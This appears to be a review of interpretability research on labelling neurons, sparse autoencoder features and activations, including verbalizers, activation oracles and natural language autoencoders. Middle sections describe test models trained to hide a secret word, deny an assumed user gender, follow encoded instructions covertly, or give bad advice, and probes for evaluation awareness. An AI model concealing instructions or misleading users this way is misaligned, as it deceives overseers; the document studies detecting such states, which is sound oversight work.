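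In the output test, the researchers set the feature to several high and low values and collect 12 short texts from the model. They do the same with two random features. Another language model then tries to pick the set of texts that matches the description, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. The output-based descriptions in the table come from multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that scores the next token.

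| Sparse autoencoder features | Top examples, input test | Top examples, output test | Output words, input test | Output words, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, between layers | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 | 49.6 | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 | 34.0 | 6.3 | 38.3 |

For the Gemma features, descriptions based on inputs did better on the input test, and those based on output words did better on the output test. For the Llama features, descriptions based on output words did much worse on the input test and no better on the output test, so their advantage depends on the model and on where the features come from. Combining the sources worked better for Gemma. When the describing model received the top examples and two lists of output words, its descriptions passed the input test 66.6% of the time and the output test 64.9%.

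Six graduate students also rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features. They preferred top-example descriptions for inputs, output-word descriptions for outputs, and combined descriptions for both. Output-word descriptions did slightly worse on outputs than the researchers had expected, perhaps because people find it hard to detect subtle changes across many texts. In a separate comparison, the language model matched descriptions to altered texts better than three students did. This suggests that people who label a unit's effects need clear displays, such as word counts with and without the intervention.

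Output words can also help researchers find inputs that a dataset lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts for supposedly dead features, and activated 62% of the features between layers and 9% of those in MLPs. But they tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, and a full sentence written from the description worked for only 12% of the features they revived. Many of the revived features activated on a start marker followed by a single token. The prompts therefore showed that these features were not dead, but gave only weak evidence that their descriptions were right.

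### One feature with two descriptions

Feature 5635 in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B has the input-based description "References to political events and milestones". Its output-based description concerns days, weeks, weekends and months. A person who saw only the examples that activate the feature most would probably expect the model to write about politics when researchers turn the feature up, but the output words suggest it would write about periods of time.

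Four invented sentences could test whether the feature responds to politics, to time, or only to both together.

| Sentence | Political event | Period of time |
|---|---|---|
| The government fell two weeks after the vote | Yes | Yes |
| The president signed the treaty | Yes | No |
| We spent the weekend at the lake | No | Yes |
| Add the onions to the pan | No | No |

If the feature is active on the first two sentences and inactive on the others, the input-based description is right about inputs. Researchers would then turn the feature up on a neutral opening, such as "I think", and count words for periods of time in the model's output. If these become more common, a better label would be "after political events, makes words for periods of time more likely". The link would make sense in news reports, which often say when something happened, but neither description includes it, so it remains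 a hypothesis until someone tests it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, including this one, they covered different aspects of the feature and together gave a fuller account. For another 23, the output-based description was a more general version of the other, and for 13 there was no clear relation. All these descriptions had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

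### Units that respond to several unrelated things

A description of a neuron may fail because the neuron has more than one meaning. When Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random sparse autoencoder features, the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts and much harder to interpret than the features.

A single phrase for a unit that responds to several unrelated topics must either leave some of them out or also cover texts on which the unit is inactive. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 of 100,000 texts: all 600 about songs, all 300 about calendars and all 100 about luggage.

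| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| songs | 1 | 0.6 |
| everyday topics (fits every text) | 0.01 | 1 |
| songs, calendars or luggage | 1 | 1 |

Only the list is accurate, and annotators can list only what they see. If they saw 15 of the 1,000 active texts at random, there would be a 20% chance that none was about luggage and only an 18% chance that at least three were, the minimum for a pattern in the BERT study. Showing only the top-activating texts can make this worse, because texts about luggage will never appear if they activate the unit less strongly than the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that if a direction combines ten concepts, its top ten sentences may show one of each, so an annotator would see no pattern.

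Some neurons only appear to have unrelated meanings. Huang and colleagues found a neuron with the description "days of the week" that also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended to miss days without "on" before them. "A day or website after 'on'" would be more accurate. Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, responded just as much to major ones, so its description should mention the size of a change. Among 100 descriptions that left out some activating inputs, they found at least six that missed the opposite of the described concept. In most cases, however, the missing inputs formed a coherent concept unrelated to the description, and no better phrase would cover both.

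When a unit responds to several meanings, annotators can group its examples first and then name each group, as the students who labelled neurons for Geva and colleagues did. If they also counted the examples in each group, readers could see which meaning is most common. Researchers can instead try a different unit, such as a sparse autoencoder feature or a group of neurons. When Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe on 16 neurons with similar descriptions, F1 rose to 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Most of the improvement came from the probe, so it is weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

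### Tests across the whole range

Many labelling procedures still use only strong activations. A baseline in *Circuit Insights* (2025) keeps the 1,000 highest activations of each feature and samples 15 of them. For a feature active on 100,000 tokens, all 15 come from the top 1% of its activations.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes both the images that most excite neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys and those that most suppress them. These neurons fire at a baseline rate, which images can raise or lower. The researchers used a computer model of each neuron to screen 1.2 million photographs, and they argue that the exciting images alone would capture only half of what the neuron encodes. Artificial neurons that take negative values may also need descriptions of both extremes. Sparse autoencoder features usually cannot go below zero, so their lowest examples are all the inputs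 that don't activate them. For those features, it is more informative to look at inputs that resemble the top examples but don't activate the feature.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests how well a language model predicts which of two images activates a feature of an image model more. Before predicting, the language model receives a separate set of images that strongly activate the feature. In some conditions it also receives the images that activate the feature least, versions of the top images in which researchers amplified or suppressed the feature, or both. The test uses 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and image network. The same design could measure how much the extra images help human participants.

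A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that people cannot distinguish from its activating examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature of Gemma 2 2B and had it write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 features that scored high on interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

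People then compared texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Poor imitation therefore did not cause most of the failures. No human description based on these examples could have separated the texts that activated the feature from those that did not. One known cause of such failures is that a feature for mathematics can fail to activate when a more specific feature for algebra activates instead.

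Tian and colleagues found poor sensitivity in only 6% of the high-scoring features. The LessWrong post *Automating interpretability with agents* overstates this result by attributing poor sensitivity to most interpretable features. The true share could be higher, though, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude almost 80% of the features they sampled, including rare ones and ones that did not respond to shortened texts.

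### Finding candidate units

Even an inaccurate description can help researchers decide where to look. Huang and colleagues accept that GPT-4's descriptions are useful for exploring hypotheses. Suppose that 20 of a network's 10,000 units respond to legal text, and that 40 units have labels that mention law, 12 of them correctly. Researchers can find 12 of the 20 by testing those 40 units instead of all 10,000. Anthropic's researchers labelled the Golden Gate Bridge feature before they tested its effects.

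This use of labels works only if researchers run the tests and can tolerate the eight missing units. A safety team that needs to find every unit involved in a dangerous behaviour cannot rely on it, because the lack of a label for a concept does not show that the network has no unit for it. The texts used to write the labels should also resemble the texts the researchers want to study. Otherwise, the researchers may search for patterns that belong to a different collection.

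If researchers have texts with and without a concept, they can rank units by how closely their activity tracks the concept instead of relying on descriptions. This ranking worked far better than descriptions in the intervention test on GPT-2 XL. Descriptions of top examples are most useful when researchers have no such texts or do not yet know which concepts to look for.

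## Labels taken from how the activation was produced

Researchers can label an activation by starting from a known fact. They build the fact into a text or a training procedure, record the resulting activation and use the fact as its label, so nobody has to read anything to produce the label. Most of the training data for verbalizers comes from this approach, but the link between the fact and the activation is stronger in some versions than in others.

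### LatentQA step by step

Pan and colleagues wanted a decoder, their word for a verbalizer, that could answer any question about an activation. They describe collecting a dataset that pairs activations with descriptions as a key difficulty. Ordinary prompts give little to describe, because a model asked about the colour of the sky replies in its default style. They therefore put an instruction, the control, in front of an ordinary message, the stimulus. The dataset took five steps:

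1. The researchers wrote a list of seed instructions by hand. These were goals, personas, or pieces of information for the model to use. OpenAI's o1-preview model suggested more, and the researchers removed duplicates.
2. o1-preview expanded each seed into a short dialogue with a control, a stimulus and a completion, which is a reply that follows the control.
3. o1-preview wrote questions and answers about the dialogue. Some ask for a description of the behaviour and others for its implications.
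4. The researchers ran the target model, the one they wanted to read, on the dialogue and recorded its activations at one layer.
5. They trained the decoder, which starts as a copy of the target model, to produce the answer from the activations and the question.

In one example, the control is a request for a brief sense of triumphant hubris. The user then admits being hesitant about ambitious goals, and the reply is a boast about having surpassed the last goal without breaking a sweat. One question is how the model will talk about past difficulties, and the answer is that it should do so with superiority and ease. The full dataset has 16,732 items: 8,703 about information in the prompt, 4,670 about goals and 3,359 about personas.

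If the decoder received the activations from the control, it could learn to copy the instruction's words. Pan and colleagues therefore often give it only the activations from the stimulus, or from the stimulus and the completion. These activations can still carry the instruction through attention. The stimulus must also not reveal the goal. The researchers showed o1-preview an example of this mistake, in which the goal is to ask a paradoxical question and the user mentions a fascination with brain teasers. In the corrected version, the user just asks for interesting thoughts.

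The decoder did well on instructions it had not seen in training. The researchers told the target model to pretend to be a famous person and gave it everyday requests. They then asked the decoder about the persona, giving it only the activations from the user's messages. With Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o used the decoder's answers to pick the right person from a varied list of 25 in 100% of cases, and from a list of 25 scientists in 92%. Random guessing would be right in 4%. With a one-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and 12%.

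A correct answer in this test means that the activations on the user's message contain information about the hidden instruction, but it does not show what that information is. The decoder may be detecting how the model is about to behave or recovering a name from the instruction.

### What the label is true of

The researchers know for certain only that the prompt contained an instruction. The label also describes how the model will behave, and the model may not follow the instruction. Pan and colleagues noticed this problem, so they strengthened some of the instructions and had o1-preview write the dialogues because it followed controls better than the target model did.

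Using o1-preview makes the completion fit the answer, but the target model then only reads a reply that another model wrote. The label "with superiority and ease" is true of o1-preview's reply, and nobody checked whether Llama would have boasted too. The questions about implications also require a guess about how the model would behave later. According to one answer, a model told to express despair through paradoxes should respond to questions about hope with more despairing paradoxes. If the target followed 90% of its instructions, and 80% of the implied answers matched its behaviour in those cases, only 72% of such labels would be right about the model.

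A pseudo-label is a label that a program infers and that is treated as correct during training. The answers in LatentQA are pseudo-labels because they aren't based on any measurement of the activation. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for activations and that their decoder may therefore hallucinate. They argue that it could not do so well at reading and steering if it were mostly hallucinating, but the strength of that argument depends on how demanding the tests are.

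### A million examples and the sources of their labels

Karvonen and colleagues call their verbalizers activation oracles. They kept the LatentQA questions but made them a small part of a much larger mixture.

| Part of the training data | Examples | Share | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | 60% | Neighbouring words in web pages and chat logs |
| Classification | 336,000 | 33.6% | Seven existing datasets, 48,000 examples from each |
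| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | 6.4% | LatentQA |

The classification data cover true and false statements, factual relations, sentiment, gender, verb tense, named entities, and whether one sentence follows from another. Human judgement enters indirectly, through the film reviews and sentence pairs, which crowd workers labelled years earlier for purposes unrelated to activations. These two datasets make up 96,000 examples, almost a tenth of the mixture.

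Context prediction needs no annotator. The program takes activations from a stretch of text and has the oracle predict the words just before or just after it. In the sentence "They closed the old bridge", it might take the activations at "closed the" and use the next two words, "old bridge", as the label. Half of the examples use a single activation, and the rest use up to 50 in a row. The program can use any text, so the supply of labels is practically unlimited, and every label is correct about the text.

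Such a label may still be wrong about the model. After "They closed the old", the model may have predicted "factory", but the label is "bridge" because somebody wrote that. Bauer and colleagues object that predicting the next words of a web page requires knowing the preceding text but not much about what the model is thinking. They replaced the web pages with reasoning the target model had written, so the following words were the model's own output. This change alone produced what they call a modest improvement on their tests, from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 corresponds to guessing.

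Context prediction nevertheless made the oracles better at other tasks. Karvonen and colleagues trained one version of an oracle on 400,000 classification and LatentQA examples and another on the same number from the full mixture, 60% of them context prediction. The second version did better on most tests, even though its training included far fewer questions with answers. Training on the full million examples improved the results further. At 400,000 examples, labels taken from the text helped more than the question-and-answer labels they replaced, but those were synthetic or reused. The experiment did not include labels that people had written for the purpose.

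The oracle generalised poorly when the researchers always took the activation from the same place in the text, so they varied the position. They also used single activations for two thirds of the classification examples, because an oracle that receives a whole sentence's activations can often solve the task by reconstructing the sentence.

### Vague and invented answers

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles' answers are often wrong guesses and rarely express uncertainty, because the training doesn't reward it. Bauer and colleagues try to fix two faults. Some answers are too generic to be contradicted, such as that the model is working through a problem. Others contain invented details, such as describing a puzzle about ice cubes as one about hen houses.

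One would expect both faults from training on labels that the activations do not support, as in the toy case of the two closed bridges. An oracle can lower its training loss by guessing or by using vague wording that fits most of the possible answers.

The largest single improvement came from replacing the LatentQA questions with better ones, which accounts for about a third of the total gain from 0.244 to 0.435. The rest came from using the model's own reasoning as training text, taking activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and adding the activations to the oracle at greater strength. The researchers call the gain in capability marginal but find the new oracle much more pleasant to use.

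Invented details became more common at first. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the new questions, which taught the oracle to make specific claims that can be wrong. As they added the other changes, the score on tests for invented details (higher is better) rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so vagueness remains the harder problem.

Some apparent failures come from how the answers are scored. An oracle based on the Qwen model tends to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. When asked whether a model was flattering the user, it was right 50% of the time, which is chance. But when scored by how strongly it leaned towards "Yes", it ranked a flattering case above an honest one 83% of the time, so the oracle had information that its one-word answers did not reflect.

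Users can also reduce invented answers by asking the same question several times. On a test that asks for a secret word, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, they kept answers for only 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. The filter removed nearly all the wrong answers, but also about three in five of the correct ones. It doesn't catch a mistake that the oracle repeats every time.

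### Questions that the text already answers

Given its training, Pan and colleagues' decoder should be able to report facts about a subject named in a prompt, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. It averaged 70% over six kinds of question, while linear probes averaged 38%. They took this as a sign that a language model is better than a linear probe at extracting information from activations.

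The comparison lacks a control for the decoder's own knowledge. A probe starts with no knowledge of the world, but a decoder that can tell the text mentions Japan can name the yen from its training. Li and colleagues supplied this control with the text-only model described earlier, which matched their trained verbalizer on average on Llama 3.1 8B. The text-only model did better at naming the country a food comes from (58% to 45%), and the verbalizer did better at naming athletes' sports (84% to 76%). These gaps are hard to interpret because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which favours a verbalizer trained to answer briefly over an ordinary chat model that tends to give long answers.

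The verbalizer does get some information from the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to verbalize Llama's activations, Ministral scored between 0% and 20% on the six kinds of question, against 41% to 84% for a copy of Llama. If general knowledge and the wording of the question were enough, Ministral would have done well too. The simplest explanation is that Ministral cannot recover the subject of the text from the activations, while the copy of Llama can and then answers from memory.

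Training on labels taken from a text rewards a verbalizer for detecting Japan in the activation and inferring "yen" from it. The label is correct, and the activation may well contain the yen, but the inference earns the same reward as detecting the yen directly. A test with labels made in the same way will not expose this shortcut.

Bauer and colleagues include a test that an oracle cannot pass by recovering only the nearby words. They take activations for identical tokens after two different openings and check whether the oracle's answers differ in a meaningful way. They also trained a model on the same tasks, giving it all the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they ran this comparison early in the project and do not consider it strong evidence. If the result held, an oracle would add little for monitoring a model whose text is available,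 though it could still help show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information.

### Planted words, facts and traits

The best way to guard against text recovery is to test for a fact that is not in the text. Researchers can train such a fact into a model, or give it to the model in a form that an outsider cannot read, and then check whether a verbalizer finds it. Facts planted this way are the closest thing the field has to ground truth.

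The secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues tested are a clear example. Each of the 20 models has its own word, such as "gold" or "moon", and declines to reveal it when prompted, so the word appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations. Another set of models had learned to assume that the user was a man or a woman and to deny it when asked. A third kind received encoded instructions and followed them without revealing them. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

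Planted facts about invented people give a cleaner test of where an answer comes from. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of Li and colleagues' biographies and shuffled the attributes, so that a name such as Maria Silva gives no clue to the person's favourite food. They trained models on the biographies and recorded the models' activations on a sentence that contained only the name. The oracle was never given the biographies. Without oracle training, the open models answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and with the full training mixture they reached about 14%. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The improvement must come from the activations, since neither the text nor the oracle's training data contained the answers, and this makes it better evidence that the oracle reads activations than a much higher score on currencies.

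In a similar test with shuffled attributes, Li and colleagues' trained verbalizer had scored only between 0% and 8%. The two results do not conflict, because Karvonen and colleagues used more varied training data and different models. Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with invented attributes, in which they trained both the verbalizer and the target model on the biographies. The verbalizer scored between 15% and 33%, and a linear probe on the same activations scored between 18% and 38%. The activations therefore held some of the information, but not in an easily extracted form.

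Researchers can plant a trait in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave each trained model and the original model the same prompt, which asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They then subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and gave the oracle the difference. An automated investigator that used the oracle's answers typically identified the subject of the training.

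Evaluation awareness would be a valuable state to plant, because in natural cases researchers don't know whether it is present. They could train a model to do something harmless, such as end its response with a particular phrase, whenever it concludes that it is being tested. This behavior would show when the state was present, and researchers could check whether a verbalizer reported a test in those cases and not in others.

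### How planted states may differ from natural ones

A planted label records what researchers did to a model, which may not have ended up in the state they intended. When the oracle-based investigator was tested on models trained on bad advice, it averaged about two points out of five. An answer earned two points for naming the subject and more for noticing that the model was unsafe. But half of the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of the six models behaved badly on unrelated questions, in 18% of its answers. "Trained on risky financial advice" was a correct label for two of the models, but "misaligned" would have been wrong for most of the six, so an oracle that left it out may have been reading the activations accurately.

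The planted biographies have a similar problem. The trained models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people, but scored close to chance when the researchers rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. Whether such a model appears to have learned Maria Silva's favourite food depends on how the question is phrased, so an oracle's failure to find the food is hard to interpret.

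A planted state may also be too easy to find. Training on a single subject tends to shift a model's activations in one direction on every prompt, including unrelated ones. Karvonen and colleagues mixed in chat data for this reason, and it made up 90% of the total for the secret-word and gender models. They still describe their test models as simplified. Ordinary post-training changes many behaviours at once, and a habit that emerges from it may not shift activations in the same way.

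The questions are easier as well. "What is the secret word in this text?" presupposes that there is a secret and that it is a word. The researchers wrote two questions for each test and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. Someone investigating a natural model has no known answers to test questions against, and may not know what to ask about. A high score on planted states therefore shows what a verbalizer can do under good conditions. A low score is more informative, because a verbalizer that misses a strong, simple state will probably miss a faint one.

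A useful control is to ask the oracle the same question about the original model's activations. If it outputs "moon" for that model, which has no secret word, the answer does not come from the planted state.

### Text scored by reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders, the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, dispense with answers altogether. One language model turns an activation h into a text z. A second model, the reconstructor R, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

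L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A text that tells the reconstructor nothing gives a value of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

If the average activation is (0.4, 0, 0.1, 1.0), its squared distance from the invented activation at "bridge", (0.8, −1.2, 0.1, 2.4), is 3.56. From the text "a sentence about a bridge", the reconstructor might produce (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 1.9), which has a squared error of 1.34. From "a bridge that somebody has closed", it might produce (0.6, −0.8, 0.1, 2.0), which has a squared error of 0.36. For this one activation, the first text explains 62% of the variance and the second explains 90%. The first model therefore learns to write texts like "a bridge that somebody has closed", without any person or program having to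 state what the activation contains.

The method still begins with labels. When the researchers started from copies of the target model, training was unstable and the texts were nonsense, because language models aren't trained to take a middle-layer activation as input in place of a word. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text cut off at random points. They trained the first model to produce each summary from the activation at the cut, and the second to produce the activation from the summary. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

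The summaries are labels of the familiar kind, since Claude wrote them from the text without seeing the activation. The finished autoencoder still writes in their style, with short paragraphs and bold headings. A penalty also keeps the texts readable. Reconstruction error alone would not ensure this, because two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers tested for such a code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

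Researchers can also check the text by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that ends in "grab it", and the autoencoder's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When they added it with enough strength, the model wrote about a mouse in roughly half of its attempts. A summary of the preceding text would not be expected to have this effect, so the result supports the claim that the model was planning its rhyme.

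In another case, the model's training data confirmed the autoencoder's output. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the output suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

### False details that survive the training

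The texts contain many false statements about the passage the model was reading, at a roughly constant rate throughout training. For a passage on Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations.

The scoring explains why such errors persist. A text scores well if it leads the reconstructor to the right region of activation space, and the title of a Korean chronicle may do that better than the words "historical records", even if the passage doesn't contain the title. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing false claims on the right theme also hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones. The pattern was too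 noisy to separate true claims from false ones in individual texts.

Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and the researchers use this as a rule of thumb. This rule has the same limit as agreement between repeated answers from an oracle. All of these checks test claims about the passage, which anyone can read. A statement about the model's own thinking, such as a suspicion that the user is Russian, can't be checked against the passage, and the error rate for such statements could be higher or lower.

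Bauer and colleagues expect autoencoders of this kind to become a better foundation for oracles than context prediction. They suggest writing new questions about topics on which many of the autoencoder's texts for one activation agree. The labels would then depend on the activation but would repeat any mistake the texts share.

### Where people could help

People already write the first instructions in LatentQA, and they could usefully write more. The instructions for o1-preview include warnings against choosing emotions around nostalgia, calmness and joy, and against overusing the words "fleeting" and "hint", which suggests that it produced a narrow range of ideas. Pan and colleagues list a lack of diversity among the limitations of their data. Someone who knows how people use a model could supply situations that another model would not produce.

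Annotators could also check whether the target model did what the label claims. They would read the target's reply to the instruction and stimulus, and reject "with superiority and ease" if the reply was modest. Labels that passed would describe actual output rather than guessed behaviour. Planted states need the same check, and annotators could question a trained model in several ways before anyone scores a verbalizer against the model's supposed knowledge. Context prediction leaves annotators nothing similar to check, because the text already supplies the right answer.

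Annotators could also remove questions that are too easy. If they can answer a question from its wording alone, or from the text around the activation, it rewards guessing or recovering that text. A text-only model can do much of this filtering. Neither annotators nor a text-only model can check whether the activation supports the answer.

People seem most needed for judging a verbalizer's answers. Bauer and colleagues tried to improve their oracle by having a language model separate good answers from bad ones. The judge was unreliable even with explicit criteria, which they call the central bottleneck. They advise researchers to read their datasets, the oracle's answers and the records of their tests themselves, because language models are poor at both writing and judging this material. An annotator with the full text can immediately see, for example, that a puzzle about ice cubes has nothing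 to do with hen houses.

A little human grading can also calibrate an automatic judge, if people grade the right cases. To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the autoencoder's texts at 50 random tokens of a conversation and have a language model grade each one. They count the conversation as showing evaluation awareness if any text gets a positive grade. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

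That sounds ample, but errors add up over 50 texts. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of texts, and did so independently, it would mark

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of conversations as aware when none of them were. The actual rate in ordinary coding sessions was 2 out of 50, so the judge probably makes far fewer such errors there. A random sample of 186 texts could not establish a rate that low. It would be more efficient for people to read every text that the judge flags. The researchers did look at the two flagged coding sessions, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

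## When a human label is worth its price

A language model can write a unit label for a fraction of a cent. Paying a person to write one makes sense only if the person's label is better, or if researchers need it for a task where machine labels cannot be used, such as checking other machine labels.

### Human and machine descriptions of the same units

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison between contractors' descriptions of neurons and GPT-4's. It scored each description by the correlation between the neuron's real activity and the activity GPT-4 predicted from the description. In a summary under the same title, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans and that most of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly. The summary gives no score for the humans, so the size of the gap is unclear.

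A year later, machine-written descriptions scored higher than human ones on a similar measure. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, describes all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons can take negative values, so each got one description for its highest values and another for its lowest. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini wrote 25 candidates for each description, and a second model, the simulator, picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activity.

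Four experts described a few neurons, and the researchers chose the one who consistently scored higher, a member of their own team. This expert described 100 random neurons from the same examples the machine received, and could score drafts with the simulator and revise them. The expert wrote about three versions per neuron in 3.6 minutes. The researchers then scored the best human description and the best machine description on new texts.

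| Simulator | Machine | Expert | Neurons on which the machine scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

Both differences in average score are statistically significant, but they can be hard to see in the descriptions. For one neuron, the machine wrote "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" with three examples, and its description scored 0.83. The expert wrote "Terms related to reinforcement learning" with seven examples, and that description scored 0.74.

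People and machines were also close in a test of MAIA, the program that runs experiments on image neurons. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the test, in which people got the same instructions and tools as MAIA. GPT-4 turned each description into 14 prompts for an image generator, seven for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. With descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and the human participants, this made 42 prompts per neuron. Another copy of GPT-4 then used each description to pick the seven prompts that should activate the neuron most and the seven that should activate it least. The better the description, the larger the difference in actual activation between the two sets. The MAIA researchers also built artificial neurons with known labels. For these, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions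 to MILAN's, but only marginally preferred them to people's.

Two other comparisons are weaker. Atkinson and Feucht report that explanations from a method called SASC scored higher than human explanations for features of BERT. However, SASC uses the same language model to write each description and the texts that test it, so phrasing that suits the model may raise the score. In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI concluded that people and language models find similar explanations for sparse autoencoder features. One person explained 35 features and the models explained 350, so this comparison could have missed small or moderate differences. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) is larger and more recent, but its crowd workers judged descriptions from five programs and none written by people.

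### Whether the score favours machine-written text

Choi and colleagues trained their simulator on machine-written descriptions, which may give similar phrasing an advantage. When they repeated the scoring with a model that had no such training, the machine's lead over the expert fell from 0.06 to 0.04. But all the scores were lower with this model, and the lead stayed at 11% to 12% of the expert's score, so the training is probably not the main reason for it. The second scorer is also a language model, however, and may work better with another model's phrasing than with a person's.

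The machine also had more attempts than the expert, 25 against about three, and scores can vary widely between attempts. Five machine descriptions of a neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab" scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. If scores for single attempts by the expert and the machine followed the same normal distribution, the best of three would average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 25 would average 1.97 above it. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the extra attempts alone would put the machine 0.11 ahead, almost twice its actual lead. This estimate is rough, because the expert revised earlier drafts instead of starting afresh each time. Still, a single machine description may be no better than a single human one. The machine may have won because its attempts are cheap, which is an advantage for anyone who needs half a million labels.

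A description with a high score may also not be what readers need. In the set used to pick the best descriptions, 20 of the 25 texts are top-activating examples, so a description that is somewhat too broad loses few points. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between descriptions and activations that people could not interpret. EleutherAI notes that the people who wrote its human explanations did not always aim for a high score, and that these explanations might need a different measure. There is some evidence that the scores reflect what people value, since Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations in the work of Bills and colleagues. A better test would give people descriptions without naming the writer and have them predict which new texts activate the neuron.

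### A kappa of 0.865 for tagging reviews

Language models can also tag texts in place of people. *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (Mondal, Garodia and colleagues, 2024) labels BERT neurons using 23 topics from product reviews, such as colour, price and packaging. Each neuron gets the topics that are most frequent in the 1% of reviews that activate it most. The researchers needed reliable topic tags to evaluate this method, so they tested whether ChatGPT could replace a human assessor. On 690 reviews, the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.865.

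Cohen's kappa measures how far two people or programs agree beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which we would expect them to agree if each gave the same number of yeses but assigned them to items at random.

The other figures in the study make it possible to estimate what 0.865 means. Half of the 690 reviews came from those that a smaller model, Flan-T5, had tagged with the topic in question. The assessor accepted 76% of these tags, and they made up 94% of all the cases in which the assessor said yes. The assessor therefore said yes to about 279 reviews, or 40%. If ChatGPT did so equally often, chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. A kappa of 0.865 then requires

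p_o = 0.52 + 0.865 × 0.48 ≈ 0.935

or about 45 disagreements in 690 reviews. By the same reckoning, Flan-T5 agreed with the assessor on about 86% of the reviews, for a kappa of about 0.71.

Kappa also depends on how common a topic is. If two taggers each say yes to 2% of texts, they would agree on 96% by chance, so 97% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.23. Choosing half of the reviews from those already tagged avoided this problem, but most topics are rarer in ordinary reviews, so the kappa measured on this sample may not hold there.

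The result supports using ChatGPT to tag clear topics in short texts. Because ChatGPT and the assessor read reviews and didn't describe neurons, the result isn't evidence that ChatGPT can describe what a neuron responds to as well as a person can. The study also doesn't report agreement between two people, so it doesn't show whether a second person would have matched the assessor more closely than ChatGPT did.

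### What each kind of label costs

EleutherAI reported that a million explanations of sparse autoencoder features cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. Each explanation takes about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar figure of $200 per million, with Llama 3.1 70B reading 40 short examples per feature.

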